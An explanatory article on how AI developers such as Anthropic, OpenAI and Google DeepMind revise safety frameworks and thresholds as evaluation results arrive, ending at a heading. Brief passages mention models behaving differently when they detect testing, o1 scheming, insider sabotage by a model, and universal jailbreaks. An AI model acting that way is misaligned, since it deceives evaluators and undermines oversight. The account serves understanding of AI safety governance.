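# How AI developers revise safety objectives as evaluation results arrive

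## Safety objectives, evaluations and the decisions that connect them

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic introduced the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts. Developers began writing frameworks voluntarily, and a few jurisdictions have since turned parts of them into legal duties.

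Developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes soon after a test result makes a planned release harder to justify. The revision may fix a rule that testing showed to be badly drawn, or it may lower a standard because it had become too hard to meet. The published text can look much the same in either case, so an outsider has to ask what the test could establish, who made the decision, when they made it, and what reason they gave.

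### Thresholds and the promises attached to them

"Safety objective" here means anything a developer says it will achieve or prevent. It may be a broad goal, such as keeping a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Testing teams can't measure a goal that broad, so developers write capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards become necessary. Most frameworks have thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for highly autonomous models. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for misuse), monitoring accounts, isolating the model from other computer systems, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

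An if-then commitment binds a developer to adopt a safeguard if a model reaches a threshold. In a typical case from Bengio and colleagues, the developer will add stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy such weapons. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) adds a fallback in which the developer stops scaling up or deploying the model if the available safeguards look insufficient.

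*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal commitment as having two indicators, one for the level of risk and one for how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches a set value, the company must ensure that the second does too. Without the second indicator, a company could meet its commitment with a filter that stops 60% of harmful requests just as it could with one that stops 99.9%.

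Developers define their risk levels quite differently. Under the framework OpenAI had in force in 2025, a "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needed safeguards. A "Critical" model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI would halt further development until its safeguards met a higher standard. Under Meta's framework of the same period, the company would not release a model that reached one level and would stop developing a model that reached another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks.

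All of these use ability as a stand-in for risk. Older safety-critical industries often state the acceptable level of risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Capability thresholds include no comparable figure for the likelihood or severity of harm, and much of their wording is loose. Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" from OpenAI's 2023 framework, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Such loose wording lets a company change what a rule requires without revising its text.

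### What a test can show

An evaluation is a test that a developer runs to inform a safety decision. It measures either what a model can do or what it tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to write malicious code but almost never do so. Most thresholds concern ability.

Automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by software, are the cheapest kind of evaluation. A developer can run one on every version of a model and compare the results. But once most models score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A high score on written questions about virology also doesn't show whether the model would help someone doing laboratory work.

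In expert assessment, specialists judge the model's answers or red-team the model, meaning they attack it as an adversary would. Experts can follow up a suspicious answer, which a fixed test cannot do. But their findings depend on who they are, what instructions they had, how many rounds of testing they did and which tools the model could use, so a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

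A controlled trial with human participants comes closest to measuring how much a model helps people in practice. Researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to the model, set everyone the same task and compare success rates. The difference between the groups is the model's "uplift". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 participants in the summer of 2025, using tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had the model. They report a gap between models' performance on computer-based benchmarks and their usefulness in a physical laboratory.

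Trials like this are slow and costly. Even with unlimited funding, researchers could not ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they set a similar task instead, and someone must then justify applying the results to the real threat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, warns that no single uplift study can answer every question about a threat and recommends that evaluators flag the limitations for outside readers.

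All three kinds of test depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but a user who makes ten independent attempts will get at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Better instructions, extra tools or more computing time can have a similar effect, and Ziosi and colleagues note that tests often give models less of these than later users will have. A success shows that the model has the ability, but the model may also have abilities that the tester's method did not bring out, so a score is a lower bound on what it can do.

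Models may widen the gap themselves, because they increasingly recognize when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. This erodes trust in some assessments, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that behavioural tests put no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

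Under an if-then commitment, it is easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold than to rule it out. One good demonstration can show that the model has crossed it. Ruling it out means showing with adequate evidence that the model has not crossed it, which requires an argument that nobody could have elicited more capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, judged that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer in that position can choose precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, without concluding that it has. Several developers did so in 2025. A developer can also build in a safety margin by acting at a score well below the one that worries it. The European Union's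 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such margins, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave them out.

### From a test result to a decision

AI companies typically handle an evaluation result in roughly the following steps. A testing team evaluates a model, often with a release date already in view. It writes a report that describes the tests, how hard the team tried to draw out the model's capabilities (elicitation), and whether the team thinks the model has reached a threshold. An advisory group of senior staff reads the report, may ask for more tests, and recommends a course. An executive, usually the chief executive or a delegate, then decides whether to continue training, release the model, release it with added safeguards, or wait. The board of directors receives the decision and the reasons for it, and in some companies can reverse it. Finally, the company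 publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's evaluations and safeguards, usually without the details most useful to an attacker. Some companies also prepare a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence that the model is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Outside testers, either individuals or organizations, may also contribute evidence during this process.

Information can be lost each time an evaluation result is passed on. The testing team knows that a score came from three days of work with an early version of the model, but the board may see only one line, "threshold not reached", and the public may get that line without the doubts in the first draft.

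Companies depart from this path in important ways, and their written rules are uneven. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practice in other high-risk industries. Ten earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides on development and release, but seven scored zero on internal audit. Only one company, the Emirati firm G42, had set up a dedicated risk committee at management level.

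Developers also use evaluation results to revise their safety objectives. Ziosi and colleagues point to a tension in standard risk-management guidance, which treats setting objectives as an early step but also recommends refining them continuously. The tension is sharper for advanced AI, because a developer may learn what a sensible threshold is only after testing a model against a poor one. A well-run company would therefore make some revisions. The difficulty is that the people revising an objective generally know which version would allow their product to be released.

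### An invented trial and four ways to respond

A company that gets an inconvenient evaluation result can apply its rule, reinterpret it, rewrite it, or replace the test. A hypothetical case shows how much these responses can differ when the evidence is the same.

Suppose a company has promised stricter safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points or more. It has also promised to rule out an increase that large before it releases a model without those safeguards. It recruits 120 novices. Of the 60 who use the model, 12 succeed (20%), and of the 60 who work without it, 7 succeed (11.7%). The measured uplift is 8.3 percentage points.

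With groups this small, luck in who landed where could account for a good part of that figure. The usual approximation for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.200 × 0.800 / 60 + 0.117 × 0.883 / 60) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −4.6 to 21.3 points. Zero lies inside it, so the trial has not excluded the possibility that the model makes no difference. Twenty also lies inside it, if only just, so the trial has not excluded the possibility that the model has reached the threshold. Real studies run into the same trouble: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and it was too small to yield statistically significant results.

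If the company applies its rule, it turns on the stricter safeguards because it promised to rule out 20 points and has failed to do so. Under this precautionary activation, some legitimate biologists will have requests refused because of a danger that may not exist.

Reinterpretation changes how people read a safety objective without changing its text. The promise did not specify how the company would judge whether it had ruled out the threshold, and the results from the same 120 novices can support quite different conclusions.

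| How the company reads the rule | Figure it compares with 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must be below 20 points | 8.3 | Release without stricter safeguards |
| The top of a 95% interval must be below 20 points | 21.3 | Apply stricter safeguards |
| The top of a 90% interval must be below 20 points | 19.2 | Release without stricter safeguards |
| The relative rise in success must be below 20% | 71 | Apply stricter safeguards |

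A statistician could defend using either the 90% or the 95% interval, but nobody could defend choosing between them after seeing that one gives 21.3 and the other 19.2. Because the framework's text doesn't change, there may be no public sign that anyone made a choice.

The company might instead replace the test. A trial four times the size with the same success rates (48 of 240 against 28 of 240) would give an interval from about 1.8 to 14.8 points, which would show that the model helps on this task, but by less than the threshold. Training the participants to use the model well would also improve the test, because the interval covers only chance variation among participants and doesn't account for weak elicitation. But the company could also drop the trial in favour of a benchmark on which the model does badly, or repeat the small trial until one run gives a comfortably low result. A larger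 trial also takes months, so it matters a good deal whether the release waits for it.

The company could also rewrite the rule. It could raise the threshold to 30 points, replace the number with a phrase such as "substantial uplift", or add a clause that lets it relax safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model. It could also lower the threshold to 10 points and require at least 240 people in each group. All of these are material changes, meaning they alter a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Raising the threshold does not always weaken the commitment. If biologists show that the laboratory task leaves out the hardest step in making a weapon, 20 points on that task may mean less than the company first believed.

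### Telling learning from a lowered standard

Any of the four responses can be sound or self-serving, so knowing which one a developer chose is not enough to judge whether it is sound. The working questions below are this reference's own. They are not an established test, and adding up the answers does not give a verdict.

A company can only learn from a trial once it has the result, so changing a rule after a trial is not suspect for that reason alone. The concern is a change that affects the decision about the model just tested. The company in the example could apply the 20-point rule to that model and adopt a new rule for the next one. If it raises the threshold to 30 in the week between the trial and the release, it has in effect written the new rule to decide that release. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data to avoid a similar problem.

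A company's stated reason for changing a threshold should follow from the evaluation result. A wide interval justifies running a bigger trial but not raising the threshold, because the trial doesn't measure how much harm 20 points of uplift would do. Evidence about the missing laboratory step is relevant to that harm, and a company that relies on this evidence should be able to produce it.

**Would an opposite result have moved the rule the other way?** Suppose novices do well with a company's model, and the company decides the task was too easy to mean much. If the novices had failed, would it have called the task too hard and lowered the threshold? This is the hardest question to answer from outside, because nobody can observe the trial that did not happen. The best available evidence is the company's past revisions. If unwelcome results regularly lead to changes in the rules and welcome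 ones never do, the company is probably not just learning from the results.

Developers often publish their own accounts of what changed between two versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outside observers cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of successive framework texts, finds that readers cannot identify most material changes from the developers' accounts, though it draws no conclusion about intent from these omissions. A company may still have had a good reason for a change it omits, but outsiders then have no stated reason to weigh and may not know that anything changed.

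## 2023 and 2024: the first safety frameworks and their first year in use

The idea behind the first frameworks came from outside the companies that adopted them. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, developed a general scheme for "responsible scaling", which Anthropic credited with inspiring its own policy. *Silent Revision* notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, framed the idea as if-then commitments. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what a company should do if it did. Proponents expected such promises to have limits. An early description, quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed for "escape clauses" that would release a company from its commitments if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model.

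### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, RSP 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems such as chess programs. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Claude 2, which might offer information about bioweapons but too unreliably to be of much use. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves.

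Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that criminal groups and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing such a model, it would have world-class experts spend dozens of hours per topic trying, and failing, to get serious help with a catastrophe. If the company's ability to build models outran its ability to protect them, it would pause training or delay release, and it undertook to plan its finances so that it could afford to. (Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in 2026.)

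Anthropic's schedule was to test for ASL-3 abilities every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without any improvement in training methods, so it rises with better methods as well as with more computation. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. A model that fell just short of triggering one test could have four times the effective compute by the next, which would leave the company a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) in which to stop. If the buffer were really only threefold, that model would pass the danger point before Anthropic tested it again.

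For self-replication, Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and another was to add a feature to Flask, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially. Five tasks is also a small sample. A model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would still pass fewer than three of five randomly drawn ones about 32% of the time.

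Anthropic did not define ASL-4 or anything above it. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, the higher ASLs would cover systems nobody had built, and the company thought that definitions written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. It offered guesses, for instance that an ASL-4 model released without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. It also promised to define ASL-4 abilities, and the tests for detecting them, before it trained an ASL-3 model. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested defining the levels with numbers. If a company set its ASL-4 threshold at an annual risk of one in 10,000 before safeguards, its ASL-3 threshold would be a hundredth of that, or one in a million.

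Anthropic planned for amendments from the start. The board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body set up to hold the company to account. The company also had to record the change in the policy before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small, and reserved a "substantial loosening" for an extreme emergency, such as an imminent global catastrophe caused by a rogue state.

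The policy also covered false alarms. If a model set off a test and Anthropic concluded that the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic could write a new one, but it had to amend the policy before it resumed training. A company following that procedure would have to replace an inconvenient test openly, while training was paused.

### The frameworks that followed

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. The company could choose any safeguards that lowered the score, so these decisions depended largely on who did the scoring and how.

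Pistillo points out that OpenAI's later models, such as o1, showed dangerous abilities that the beta framework did not cover, including scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. OpenAI replaced the beta framework in April 2025.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its first Frontier Safety Framework, which it called exploratory and aimed to implement fully by early 2025. The framework listed "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a wider interval than Anthropic's, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company has since replaced that version as well.

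The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write frameworks of their own by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. As Pistillo describes the commitments, each company would assess the risks of its models, define its own thresholds beyond which the risk was unacceptable without safeguards, and say what those safeguards would be. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024.

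### Anthropic reviews its own compliance

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced RSP 1.0 with RSP 2.0. The same day it published a review of how well it had followed the old version, listing four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. The review is still on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, a minor delay that it said its teams had used to improve their elicitation. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A few days' grace would have covered the delay, but Anthropic justified the extra three months by saying that the old timetable had made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

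Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, called the new rule weaker, though he thought six months seemed fine for the time being. He mainly objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. The company aimed to finish each assessment within about a month of its falling due, so two sets of results could arrive about seven months apart even if everything went to plan.

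Anthropic had also replaced the five placeholder tasks with a different autonomy test. To do this without a formal amendment, it had to choose one reading of a muddled text. The main body of RSP 1.0 tied the threshold to the tasks listed in an appendix, while the appendix described those tasks as placeholders. Stein-Perlman at first accused the company of misdescribing a threshold as only a warning line. He withdrew the charge after another reader reread the wording and largely sided with Anthropic.

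RSP 2.0 changed the substance of the test as well as its wording, and the new test may well have been better, as Anthropic claimed. Doing well on tasks of this kind no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, but became a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing and faster preparation. The new automatic trigger for autonomy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI development enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic estimated that rate at roughly a 35-fold increase in effective compute a year, so the second condition would require an increase of about 1,000-fold in a single year (35² = 1,225).

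Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place, and that it now believed such abilities did not require ASL-3 protection. The company cited no test result or study to support this belief in its list of changes.

In some of the evaluations, testers had not always used basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic had therefore not followed RSP 1.0, which called for testing with close to the best techniques the company knew of. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In its earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, which Stein-Perlman quotes, the testers expected that they had substantially under-elicited that model. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy wrote in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post that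 there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that they were unlikely to have reached them even with better techniques.

Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically so that it could apply the rule better. It also rewrote the standard, dropping a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation and requiring testers to match what a realistic attacker could do, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. A company that took the new standard seriously could test more rigorously than before, but outsiders would find compliance harder to check because people can disagree about what a realistic attacker would do.

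The last lapse was that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to show that the sixfold buffer existed, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It said current techniques could not give a confident figure, and that the risk was small as long as models' abilities improved smoothly with scale. In RSP 2.0, it replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much the test results would improve before the next round.

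The case for this change was stronger than the case for the six-month interval, because a company cannot keep a promise that depends on a measurement nobody knows how to make. But the fourfold testing interval had been safe only because the buffer was larger than fourfold, and Anthropic kept the interval while dropping that assumption. A new footnote partly addressed the problem by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, allow less than a fourfold increase before the next test for a model just below a threshold.

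### Learning or a relaxed rule

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic presented all this as the result of a year's experience. It argued that the lapses had posed minimal risk and that its models were still well short of the thresholds. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

A fair amount of evidence supports this account. RSP 1.0 required Anthropic to report shortfalls to its board and the Trust but not to the public, and the company published them anyway. It also made some of its rules stricter. RSP 2.0 committed it to commissioning an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. More importantly, the company now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it.

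The critics were more worried that the policy was becoming less specific. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, objected that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions and was in effect asking people to trust it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post quoted a SaferAI employee who had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience. Someone replying in the thread agreed that the new policy was vague but doubted that the old thresholds had ever been precise, because the tasks behind the 50% figure were only illustrative. Stein-Perlman argued that with fewer specifics, much more depended on the procedure, which was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

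Anthropic also made changes unrelated to the four lapses. In 2023 it had written that dangerous models from other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own. In RSP 2.0 it added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

The promise to define ASL-4 in advance also disappeared. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, raised this in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later said that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, and it had added thresholds beyond ASL-3 in March 2025. As Lovely replied, the original promise had also covered the tests for detecting those capabilities, and the policy did not contain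 those tests.

The best evidence that the October 2024 revision was not self-serving is that no release seems to have depended on it. Anthropic's own results put its models far from any threshold under the old rules, although some of those results came from tests with weak elicitation. But the company made three of the four requirements it had missed easier to meet, by lengthening the interval, demoting the autonomy trigger and dropping the buffer. The buffer was the only one of the three for which the review itself showed why the old rule had to change. The longer interval is a reasonable judgement about how testers should spend their time, but it also relaxed a deadline that the company had just missed.

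Anthropic replaced RSP 2.0 with version 2.1 in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months under the rewritten policy and sets itself public goals for safety that are "no hard commitments".

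## 2025: safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below its biological weapons threshold to need only the baseline ASL-2 protections. But the model had given participants in Anthropic's trials some help with tasks that stood in for weapons work, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the next level up, although it had not concluded that the model needed those protections.

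Anthropic calls this threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compares that help with what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. As under RSP 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company added that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

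The test results were only part of the reason for the activation. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided soon after the Sonnet 3.7 launch to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and start finding their faults. Once the company found that it could not rule out the threshold, its policy left it little choice, although its public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes the decision as caution that the policy allowed.

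### The biological tests

Anthropic reported the tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released together. It tested several versions of each model during training, including some without safety training, and gave its decision-makers the highest score any version reached. It withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish.

The most direct test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

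Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less in this trial would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 times and Opus 4's was 2.53 times, both within the acceptable range. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 4 too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out that it had reached the capability threshold.

That was a sensible reading of a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given an uplift of 2.8, and Anthropic reported the control group's average as uncertain by 13 points either way. The upper line is harder to make sense of. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that five times 25% is 125%, and Anthropic did not state whether a plan could score more than 100%. If 100% was the maximum,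 no model could have shown an uplift above 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Epoch AI could not tell where any of these lines came from, and Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric.

The trial also measured only written plans, and every participant made at least one critical error. Even so, few developers had run a similar trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists one only for Anthropic, although Epoch AI mentions an earlier one that Meta ran on Llama 3.

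Anthropic's other tests for CBRN-3 gave mixed results.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, which the model works through with software tools | Below 50% rules out the threshold; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83%, with five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
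| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' screening | A workable design for at least one pathogen that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
| Public benchmark on laboratory work | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

Only the first virology task clearly indicated danger. The image questions were no longer useful, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Opus 4's score on the weapons questions was on the safe side, but it was one point lower than the scores of two older Claude models, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

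Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps on the path to a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

The Sonnet 4 decision shows how much judgement Anthropic used in applying the phrase "rule out". The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the middle band where Anthropic's own rule calls for more evaluation. Its group in the planning trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 anyway and planned further tests, which it did not expect to change the decision. It had reasons to treat Sonnet 4 differently from Opus 4. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 much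 like Sonnet 3.7, and its uplift of 1.70 was not far above the older model's 1.53. But someone applying the rule literally could say that Anthropic had not ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4 either.

Before using ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that little had changed. Opus 4 scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable for these questions, though it wouldn't apply to a task where the attacker could check the answer. An outside expert who questioned the model for two days found it about as capable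 as Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from ASL-4.

Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests largely left out hands-on laboratory skill and the difficulty of getting into a suitable laboratory. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in switching on safeguards, because the same tests left the danger plausible. When a rule requires developers to show that a model is safe, weak tests are a reason to apply safeguards.

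### The safeguards that followed

Anthropic's main new protection against misuse was a set of real-time classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful material, at first only material about biological weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. Anthropic's advisers thought that an amateur would need help over a long period, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of limited use.

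Other systems look for jailbreaks after they have happened, a bounty programme pays people who report them, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for them. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from certain blocks. When Anthropic reran the biology questions from its standard safety tests with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. They also moderately increased computing costs and led to some refusals of legitimate requests.

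Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Employees need a second person's approval to access them, and the permission expires. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to take 5–10% of its staff and reported that it took 5.2%.

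Whether all this met the standard depended on how Anthropic interpreted it. The policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous ability, but it sets no numerical threshold. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, and rejected any reading that would impose burdens disproportionate to the benefits. Anthropic at least published its interpretation along with its conclusion, so outsiders can dispute it.

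Anthropic called the activation provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them.

### Two policy changes before the launch

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the two months before it released Opus 4. RSP 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, mostly added detail. It introduced CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. It also split the AI research trigger's two conditions into separate thresholds. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would require ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model that could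 dramatically speed up AI progress would require at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states.

Anthropic needed the new biological threshold immediately, because it could hardly show that Opus 4 was below ASL-4 without saying what would require ASL-4. It had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards themselves.

In the changelog for RSP 2.1, Anthropic also explained why it dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a reasonable argument against grouping abilities into levels, but a weaker one against writing the next tests early. Anthropic's shorter summary on its policy page includes the new promise but not the one it replaced.

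RSP 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, according to the dates in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). It changed only one footnote, about which employees the company must be able to stop from stealing the weights. Before the change, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. It now excluded everyone working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning any employee who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

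Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little risk. For the lower AI research threshold, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

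Critics thought Anthropic had lowered its requirements so that it could meet them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made this complaint shortly after the launch, and also objected that the company had made the change quietly and at the last minute.

Anthropic's argument holds if a thief keeps the weights private, but it is less convincing if the thief publishes them, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without classifiers. Anthropic warned in its activation report that stolen weights could give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access central to its threat model.

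The timing is also hard to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. The published test results for Opus 4 don't explain the change, since none of them had any bearing on what employees might steal. Anthropic called the revision minor, but changing whom a security standard covers is material. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have failed under the old wording. The two-person approval rule does hinder a lone thief, and the company said it would keep working on sophisticated insiders. Still, it made its security standard easier to meet in the same month that it read its capability threshold more strictly than its trial result required.

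### OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the same point

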